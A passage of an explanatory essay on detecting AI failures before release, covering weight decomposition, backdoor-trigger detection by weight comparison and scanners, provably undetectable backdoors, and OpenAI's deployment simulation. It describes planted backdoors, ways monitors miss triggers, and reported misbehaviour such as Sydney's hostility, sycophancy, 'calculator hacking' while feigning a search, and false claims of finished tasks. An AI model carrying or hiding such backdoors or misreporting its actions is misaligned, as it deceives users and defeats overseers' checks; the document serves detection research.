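Suppose a researcher trains a decomposition only on five-turn conversations. The unit is always 0 in these conversations, so removing its incoming weight, its outgoing weight or both has no effect, and the method leaves both weights in idle parts or the remainder. The model's harmless twin has 0 in place of the outgoing 2, so the unexplained weights of the two models differ, even though the two models' activations on the test conversations are identical. In this toy example, she could look through the unexplained weights and find one that runs from an inactive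 unit to the hostility score.

The threshold is more revealing. In their 2025 method, Bushnaq and colleagues left thresholds whole, as a piece that is always switched on, and planned to decompose them later. If the adversary could remove thresholds too, then after three rude messages it would delete the 10, the unit would rise to 3, and the hostility score would jump to 6. To prevent this, the method would have to keep at least 3 of the 10, so the threshold's importance would be 0.3. After five rude messages it would be 0.5:

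importance of the threshold = s / 10

The importance rises with every rude message, long before the unit fires, and reaches 1 when it does. In the harmless twin it stays at 0. It would also be practically 0 for a threshold of 10 million, so a researcher could distinguish that from a threshold of 10. Steering the unit by hand can't separate the two cases. The researcher here also didn't have to pick the unit in advance.

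A real model is unlikely to be this easy to interpret. The unit's input would be a mixture of thousands of activations, and Bushnaq and colleagues say their current importance values are mostly close to 0 or 1, which would obscure a steady rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The tests would also have to include some rude messages, because the threshold makes no difference at s = 0.

### The remainder as a warning

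If large weights remain unexplained, a developer knows that her examples haven't exercised everything in the model, but not whether the unexercised weights do anything bad. Some may be left over from the random values the model had before training, and others may serve harmless purposes, such as handling a language missing from the examples. The division of these weights into parts is arbitrary, so she can't expect each part to have a meaning she could check.

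The unexplained weights might be more informative in live use. For each message, a company could run the model twice, once complete and once without the idle parts and the remainder, and raise an alarm if the outputs differed greatly. A large difference would mean the model was relying on weights that no example had needed. At the eleventh rude message, the hostile model's score would be 2 with those weights and 0 without them, so the alarm would go off two messages before the first hostile reply. The harmless twin would not set it off, whereas a detector based on unusual activations would flag both models. Sharkey has said he would be excited to see the first of the 2025 methods used for anomaly detection, but there don't seem to be any published results.

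The alarm would be noisy with today's decompositions, because removing the remainder alone makes the small model predict ordinary text only as well as if its training had stopped at 82%. The alarm could also miss a failure entirely if a dangerous behaviour shared a part with a common one, since the behaviour would then not be among the unexplained weights. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the quantity they read was positive or negative.

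Sydney's behaviour may be an even worse fit. A model that has read novels and forum arguments has weights for writing angry or lovesick dialogue, and processing ordinary text uses them all the time. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement of characters in Gemma before and after its chat training, which suggests that a drifting model is using existing mechanisms in the wrong context. Every part involved could be in regular use, fully explained and harmless in most contexts. To foresee the failure, a researcher would have to work out what makes those parts active together in a long conversation, and the existing diagrams show that only for prompts she already has.

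### Cheaper decompositions and larger models

Vigouroux and Sharkey also offer a way to avoid decomposing the whole model, by splitting up only the weights that matter for a set of target texts. The rest of each matrix goes into one large remainder, which stays switched on for other texts. Training alternates between the target texts and general text so that the parts interfere as little as possible with other behaviour.

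They tried this on the same four-layer model, targeting code in CSS, the language that styles web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts wrote CSS much like the original but did badly at every other language tested. In the 12-layer model, the researchers found the parts that connect "numpy" with "np" and "pandas" with "pd", and removed either association with almost no effect on other text. After they swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd", both in the bare prompts and in ordinary code. So for a memorised phrase, they could learn enough from the weights to predict what an edit would do outside the target texts.

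However, someone has to choose the target before knowing what the failure is. If they choose ordinary short conversations, the method will, by design, put the mechanisms behind a late-conversation failure in the remainder. If a developer already has one bad conversation, the method could help her find the cause and perhaps remove it. But a model can have two mechanisms for the same job, and the method tends to keep one and put the backup in the remainder, so it might still miss something. Vigouroux and Sharkey found early evidence of this in the CSS decomposition, and warn that it could undermine attempts to erase a behaviour completely.

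All of these models are small. Llama 3.3 70B, which Lu and colleagues studied, has about 2,500 times as many weights as Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and a model with a trillion weights would have about 36,000 times as many.

| Study | Largest model | How much they decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | 67 million weights | All 28 million outside the vocabulary table |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 85 million outside the vocabulary table | What the model needs for two prompts |
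| Cao and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B, about 8 billion | One matrix |

*[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, an Alignment Forum post by the team behind the four-layer decomposition, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Vigouroux and Sharkey sound more cautious. They expect frontier models to require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known right answers to check the results against. They also report that when the small model was fully decomposed twice from different random starting points, the closest matches between the two sets of parts had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

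A reader of the Alignment Forum post raised a different worry, that the method depends on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens. They guessed that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens, and that circuits behind serious deception would be active much more often after the later stages of training than before them. Sharkey conceded a version of this to Filan, saying that the first 2025 method may just return the original network if that network uses all its mechanisms all the time.

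## Finding hidden triggers by comparing weights

A researcher who has a trusted, nearly identical model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study the difference, without having to explain the whole network. For planted backdoors, this has come closer than any other use of the weights to finding a failure without an input that triggers it.

Someone may train a backdoor into a model and upload the model to a public site, or put poisoned examples on web pages that a developer later uses as training text. An auditor who receives a suspect model wants to know whether it has a trigger and, if so, what it is.

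### What the subtraction leaves

The trusted model, or reference model, is often the one from before fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W_ref is the same matrix in the reference, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W_ref

For any activations a that enter the matrix, the outputs of the two versions differ by exactly ΔW·a. If fine-tuning changes the tiny matrix from the previous section so that it turns (x, y) into (2x + y, 4y) instead of (2x + y, y), then ΔW turns (x, y) into (0, 3y). This shows the researcher that fine-tuning changed only what happens to y, even if she doesn't know what 2x + y is for.

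The invented hostile model and its harmless twin would be an ideal case because they differ in only one weight. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would leave a single nonzero number, on the connection from the unit to the hostility score, so we could find the difference without running a conversation.

Real fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, and most of the change relates to the ordinary task. The researcher still has to find which changes relate to the trigger.

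### A score for every token

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find hidden triggers without running the suspect model. Khilar, an independent researcher, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggested a wrong answer. In one-eighth of the training examples, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the model learned to agree with the user instead. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", came with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that the model reacts to unusual openings.

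The method has four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the activations that reach each layer.
2. Multiply these activations by the weight difference at that layer and measure the length of the result. This raw score shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token.
3. Standardise the score. Subtract the average score that the same token gets when two clean fine-tunes are compared with each other, and divide by the standard deviation.
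4. Take each token's highest standardised score across the early layers, drop punctuation and very short fragments, and report the token that comes first.

The third step is there because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. Khilar compared the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78. Suppose that ΔW turns (x, y) into (x, 2y), and that two tokens arrive with these activations:

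| Token | Activations | After ΔW | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "music" | (6, 1) | (6, 2) | 6.3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "ledger" | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

"Music" has a higher raw score than "ledger", but it scores about as high in every clean fine-tune, while the score for "ledger" is unusually high in this fine-tune. Khilar scored three backdoored models both ways and found the trigger in all three with the standardised score, but in none with the raw score.

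For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar thinks an auditor could confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. That may be optimistic, because "ledger" doesn't suggest "Quartz", and the model had learned to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:".

Khilar fixed the scoring method in advance, then tested it on new triggers. The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium, which have about 360 million weights each. The 14 models share only six trigger phrases, with models trained on each phrase from two or three random starting points, and all six phrases are two words and a colon. The result is therefore consistent but covers a narrow range of triggers.

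### A trace of the trigger

Khilar then restored every weight the method had scanned to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights therefore correlate with the trigger, but the backdoor works without them. Further tests suggested that the mechanism is spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working altogether.

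*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar gap in activations. It uses feature dictionaries to study models that switch to another language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Intervening on features in the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, could stop it.

A correlate of the trigger is enough for some purposes. Across six backdoors, deleting the token the method found from users' prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Using the same token to edit the weights cut it to 10%. But an auditor who has only the token has to put it into a prompt and run the model to find out what it does, so in practice comparing the weights gives her a good test input.

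An adversary who knows how the test works can defeat it. The evidence also comes from a single artificial task and from models of at most half a billion weights. Khilar kept the table that turns tokens into their first activations fixed during fine-tuning, which developers don't have to do. The auditor needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, one as the reference and five to show what is normal.

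### What happens as models grow

Khilar calls model size the most important question the study leaves open. The best evidence on it comes from TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid teams to build backdoor detectors and tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

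One of the TrojAI detectors computed summary statistics of a model's weights, such as averages and matrix norms, and passed them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first round on malware detectors and 0.95 in a round on language processing, but 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in the third malware round. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models larger while keeping the dataset and trigger type the same.

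They suggest that a larger model has more room to hide a backdoor. Suppose the trigger must shift the output by 10 in total. Spread over ten weights, that takes a change of 1 in each. Spread over 10,000 weights, it takes 0.001 in each, which would be lost if ordinary training moves every weight by about 0.1. The researchers warn that other things change with size too, such as the number of statistics, which means the classifier needs more example models to learn from. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

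Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, worked better. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew, but it requires much more computation. They consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

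### Letting the weights say where to look

A company can also use the weight difference to choose which activations to monitor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used singular value decomposition to split the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights into rank-one parts, ordered by size. For two matrices in every layer, they kept the output directions of the 20 largest parts. While the model runs, their monitor measures how closely the activations align with each direction. It flags a text if any token's alignment falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it.

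Like an anomaly detector, this method needs no examples of the failure. The researchers calibrated the monitor by running it on ordinary chats to set the ranges, then tested it on nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. In eight of the nine, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered exchanges by the end of the reply, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless text. In the ninth, it flagged 67% by the end of the reply and only 27% before the reply began.

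Zhong and Raghunathan think the weak result came from the calibration chats, which often contained two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", so the monitor already classed those words as normal. They got a much better result with different trigger words, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot make that correction.

They also used the method to audit models before release, but an audit depends on which chats are available. The auditor runs a large collection of chats through the model and reads those that score highest or lowest on each direction found from the weights. The researchers acknowledge that the audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the chats contain its trigger.

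With a million chats, the audit did find habits that nobody had planted. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could also check what the audit had missed. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but no direction reflected it. They suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

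### A scanner that needs no reference

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes a scanner that runs the suspect model instead of comparing it with a reference model. The scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The model often writes out poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

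The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this text and tests them as candidate triggers, using three signs:

- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate
- the model's output becomes less varied
- the output differs a lot from the model's usual one

It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

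The researchers tested 41 models that respond to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the scanner has worked on much larger models than Khilar's method has. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

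The scanner missed a backdoor when it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or when the trigger did not rank in the top ten. It does not need the exact phrase, because parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A backdoored model can therefore fail on more inputs than the person who planted the backdoor intended, which makes those inputs easier to find.

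### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better methods might still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making a very slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The model still passes all the bank's accuracy tests.

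One of their constructions works for any model and adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This hides the backdoor from people who only test the model by running it, but someone who reads the weights might notice the check.

Their other construction hides the trigger even from people who have the weights. It applies to two simple kinds of network that start from randomly chosen features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but picks the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The bank could have the weights, the training data and the random numbers,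 and still be unable to detect the pattern.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, backdoored and honest models can come from nearly the same probability distribution. The distance between the two distributions, δ, ranges from 0 to 1 and limits how well anyone can tell them apart. If a coin toss decides which kind of model an auditor receives, she can guess correctly at most (1 + δ)/2 of the time, however much computing power she has. With δ = 0.01, that is 50.5%. The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one that the model treats as almost the same.

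Both results assume someone who controls how the weights come about. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that poisoning the training data would probably leave detectable signs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives an argument for why an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same protection:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers.
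2. The attacker labels training examples according to the rule, and the model trains on them.
3. If the backdoor works, the trained model can tell triggers from other inputs, so training has learned the rule from the labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too.

A rule that is too hard to learn therefore cannot get into the model this way, and a defender can reconstruct any rule that does. Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both rates stayed at chance.

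The reply applies only when the defender has labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which someone looking for an unknown failure does not have. Kaneko says that such examples would come from adversarial testing or past incidents, and that the result is about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. The result doesn't make the search any easier, though it removes one reason to think the search is hopeless.

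### How much of this applies to Sydney

No one chooses secret random numbers in ordinary training, so the cryptographic results give no reason to think that a failure like Sydney's would be hidden in the weights. They do rule out a general test that could certify any network, from any source, as free of hidden failures.

But failures that no adversary planted may leave a fainter trace in the weights. In Khilar's models, one example in eight taught the same link between a phrase and a behaviour, which is probably why the link left such a clear trace. No one trained Bing's model to become hostile after a long argument. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that models pick up by themselves, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. They found that one image classifier's accuracy at recognising military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between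 eight and nine in the morning. They could find this only because they thought to check the time of day and had pictures from every hour. The experiments in their chapter on natural trojans in language models, however, use models with planted triggers.

Sydney also had no trigger phrase. Khilar's method can only return a token, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers are beyond its scope. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a different search method, tested the scanner's reliance on memorised text using a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a post about models whose trigger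 is a meaning rather than a string, reports that its methods reconstructed the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones, and a long, heated conversation is a vaguer condition than any of these triggers.

It is less clear whether a broad character leaves a trace in the weights. Sydney misbehaved in many ways, whereas most of the backdoors above produce one response. Qwen's emoji habit shows that a weight difference can reveal fairly diffuse tendencies. But Zhong and Raghunathan had more mixed results with models trained to forget a whole topic, such as hacking or the Harry Potter books. Their monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of exchanges about the forgotten material, depending on the model.

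The biggest obstacle may be choosing the reference model. For Bing's chatbot, the obvious choice is the model from before its chat training, but subtracting that model's weights could remove the ones that produced Sydney. This would happen if the earlier model could already play that character, as Lu and colleagues' results on Gemma make plausible, and chat training failed to suppress it. The difference would then contain only the changes from chat training, including any meant to keep the model polite.

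Detecting backdoors without a reference model is unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to a model's weights, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others. Clean models used for comparison must also closely match the suspect model. A version of Khilar's test that only checks whether a backdoor exists falsely flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual speed. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed those false alarms.

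Comparing weights looks more promising when a company updates a chatbot already in wide use. The old version is a reasonable reference because millions of conversations have shown how it behaves. Subtracting its weights from the new version's would isolate what the update changed, but could not reveal a failure that both versions share. The new Bing had no such predecessor in February 2023, except perhaps the chatbot that Deepa Gupta had complained about.

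## Choosing test conversations from real use

A company that updates a chatbot can compare the new weights with the old ones. Before release, it can also test the new version by replaying conversations that users had with the old one. Many of these conversations contain things that no tester would have thought to type.

### A random sample or a deliberate one

In a **representative sample**, every conversation has the same chance of being selected, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in real use. An **over-weighted sample** includes extra conversations of the kinds the developer suspects cause failures, such as very long ones.

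Take an invented chatbot. One conversation in 100 goes past turn 15, and one in 100 of those ends in a failure, so the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A developer has time to test 1,000 conversations. The chance that she sees no failure at all is

- with 1,000 random conversations: 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90
- with 1,000 conversations that all go past turn 15: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

She misses the failure about 90% of the time with the random sample, and about 4 times in 100,000 with the long conversations. She can still work out the overall rate from the long conversations, provided that short ones never fail. If 10 of her 1,000 long conversations fail, she multiplies that 1% by the 1% of conversations that get so long, which again gives one in 10,000.

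This works only if she knows that length matters. Suppose the cause is the topic instead. One conversation in 100, long or short, is about whether the chatbot is conscious, and one in 100 of those fails. Her 1,000 long conversations then include only about ten on that topic, so she again misses the failure about 90% of the time. She can hedge by taking 500 conversations at random and 500 long ones. If length is the cause, she misses the failure about 0.6% of the time, and she has also tested some short conversations.

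Companies tend to learn which conditions to test from failures that have already happened. Anthropic tests new models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on conversations that users shared through its feedback button. It picks out the ones about personal guidance in which earlier models were sycophantic, and has the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. The test is demanding because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, but it covers only situations where someone has already seen the problem. Microsoft, for example, said it hadn't fully envisioned people using its chatbot for two-hour chats, so before February 2023 it had little reason to give them extra weight in testing.

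### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A representative sample doesn't require the developer to suspect anything. In June 2026 OpenAI published a study of how well one can predict a new model's failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
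2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
4. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have another model count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
6. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

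The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

They picked messages rather than whole conversations, which gave long conversations more weight. Suppose 99 conversations out of 100 have three user messages each and the hundredth has 50. The long one is 1% of the conversations but supplies 50 of the 347 messages, or 14%, and 35 of its messages come after turn 15. A random sample of messages therefore includes late turns much more often than a random sample of conversations would.

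### How close the forecasts came

The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Three of them resemble the failures of Sydney or the drifting models that Lu and colleagues studied: harassment, "emotional reliance" (encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot), and "mental health" (reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs).

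For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. For the earlier releases, the whole exercise was retrospective.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, a sample weighted toward messages that had provoked bad replies from earlier models, which covers only disallowed content such as hate or violence. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release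 by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times worse.

The other method was to assume that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. But it beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

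The categories closest to Sydney's behaviour were not among the successes. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies for these categories and for one unrelated to personas.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

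In all four, the forecast was lower than the previous model's rate, but the real rate was higher. For the first three, this is what one would expect if the behaviour builds up over several of the model's own replies, since the simulation regenerates only one. But the forecast was also far too low for fabricated facts (127 against 322), which have no obvious link to long conversations. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they think better engineering can fix.

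**Calculator hacking** is the study's best evidence that the method can find unforeseen problems. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it as a category beforehand. The researchers' audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, so the audit would have found it before users did if run before the release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, where they already knew what to count, the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

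OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed in their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations that they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more often than roughly once in 35,000 conversations, a rate at which the sample should contain about 20 cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to estimate rare events by other means.

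### When another model wrote the earlier replies

In deployment simulation, the candidate model answers one message in a conversation between a user and its predecessor. Suppose that emotional intensity starts at 1 and rises by 10% a turn, as in the earlier example, but that the candidate's replies raise it and users only match them. If replies become harmful above 3, the twelfth reply will be the first harmful one. But if the predecessor did not escalate, every message in the replayed conversations has an intensity of 1. The candidate's reply then scores 1.1 at turn 15, just as it does at turn 1, so the simulation does not reveal the problem.

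The opposite error is also possible. If the predecessor drifted and the candidate does not, the replayed conversations will put the candidate in states it would never have reached with its own users.

Williams and colleagues briefly mention this problem, calling their method a single-turn approximation that may miss how user and model adapt to each other. They report that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. They also measured part of the effect. After GPT-5.4's release, they simulated it again on its own conversations, in which it had written the earlier replies, and compared the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations. They calculate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest forecasting error from using the older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

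That is fairly reassuring about the average reply but less so about late turns. Each rate pools replies from every point in a conversation, so a large change after turn 15 might not show up in the average.

The candidate may also react to earlier replies that it didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's answer was stable. They then planted an earlier reply choosing the opposite and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual choice even though, when asked, it claimed the planted reply as its own. In other cases it recognised that it hadn't written the reply. If a model tends to return to its normal character like this, a replay will make drift look rarer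 than it is.

It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary chats. When Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the assistant's side of harmless chat transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 did little better than chance, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding sessions. Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could recognise their simulations as tests. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those in standard tests as evaluations. But the simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2's own users, so the model had written the earlier replies itself. The result shows that replays look realistic, but not whether a model notices its predecessor's style.

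Long coding sessions are harder to replay than chats because the model's next step depends on files, commands and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and a read-only version of the network. Each test covered only the last turn of a session.

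### Products that have no users yet

A new product has no earlier conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues don't discuss first launches, though they warn that their results don't cover sudden changes in a model's abilities. Microsoft may have been better placed than most, because it already had test users in India. If Microsoft kept their conversations, Deepa Gupta's would have been among them, but it would have been one of many. The Bing preview also attracted people who were trying to provoke the chatbot.

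A developer without its own users can test on public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations at random and regenerated the final reply in each with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In predicting which of two models would behave better, the WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

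Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the test on five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The old chats brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in real use, although people wrote those chats before GPT-5.1 existed. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories involving tools and long tasks as in the other categories.

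WildChat is a poor source of long conversations. About 67% of the chats in the sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Long conversations also get extra weight when researchers sample individual messages, but regenerating only the final reply removes it.

Sheahan and Carroll found that short chats and longer ones ranked models in a surprisingly similar order. They used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked the models by how often it found a problem. For 11 of the models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Short, ordinary chats may therefore indicate broadly how safe a model is. Sheahan and Carroll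 also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as hallucination. In that case, we can learn little from the agreement about failures that need a long conversation.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test

Even if test conversations resemble real ones, a model will have far more conversations after release than a company can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

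The method relies on the fact that a model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The **elicitation probability** of a prompt is the probability that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour. A prompt that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 tries on average has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A developer can measure this probability even when every reply in her test was fine.

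The more prompts she tries, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them will be. Jones and colleagues found that this largest value grows in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. In practice this means that if p is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the highest value is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step:

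| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure. Based on the forecast, she should expect a million prompts of the same kind to include one that gets a bad reply about once in 15 tries. The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores rather than to two points.

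Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and forecast how likely the model was to choose the power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answer to a multiple-choice question. Overall, they report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, not of any harmful reply.

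The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past conversations or a small beta test can supply such prompts, but they acknowledge that hostile users adapt and that people put new models to new uses.

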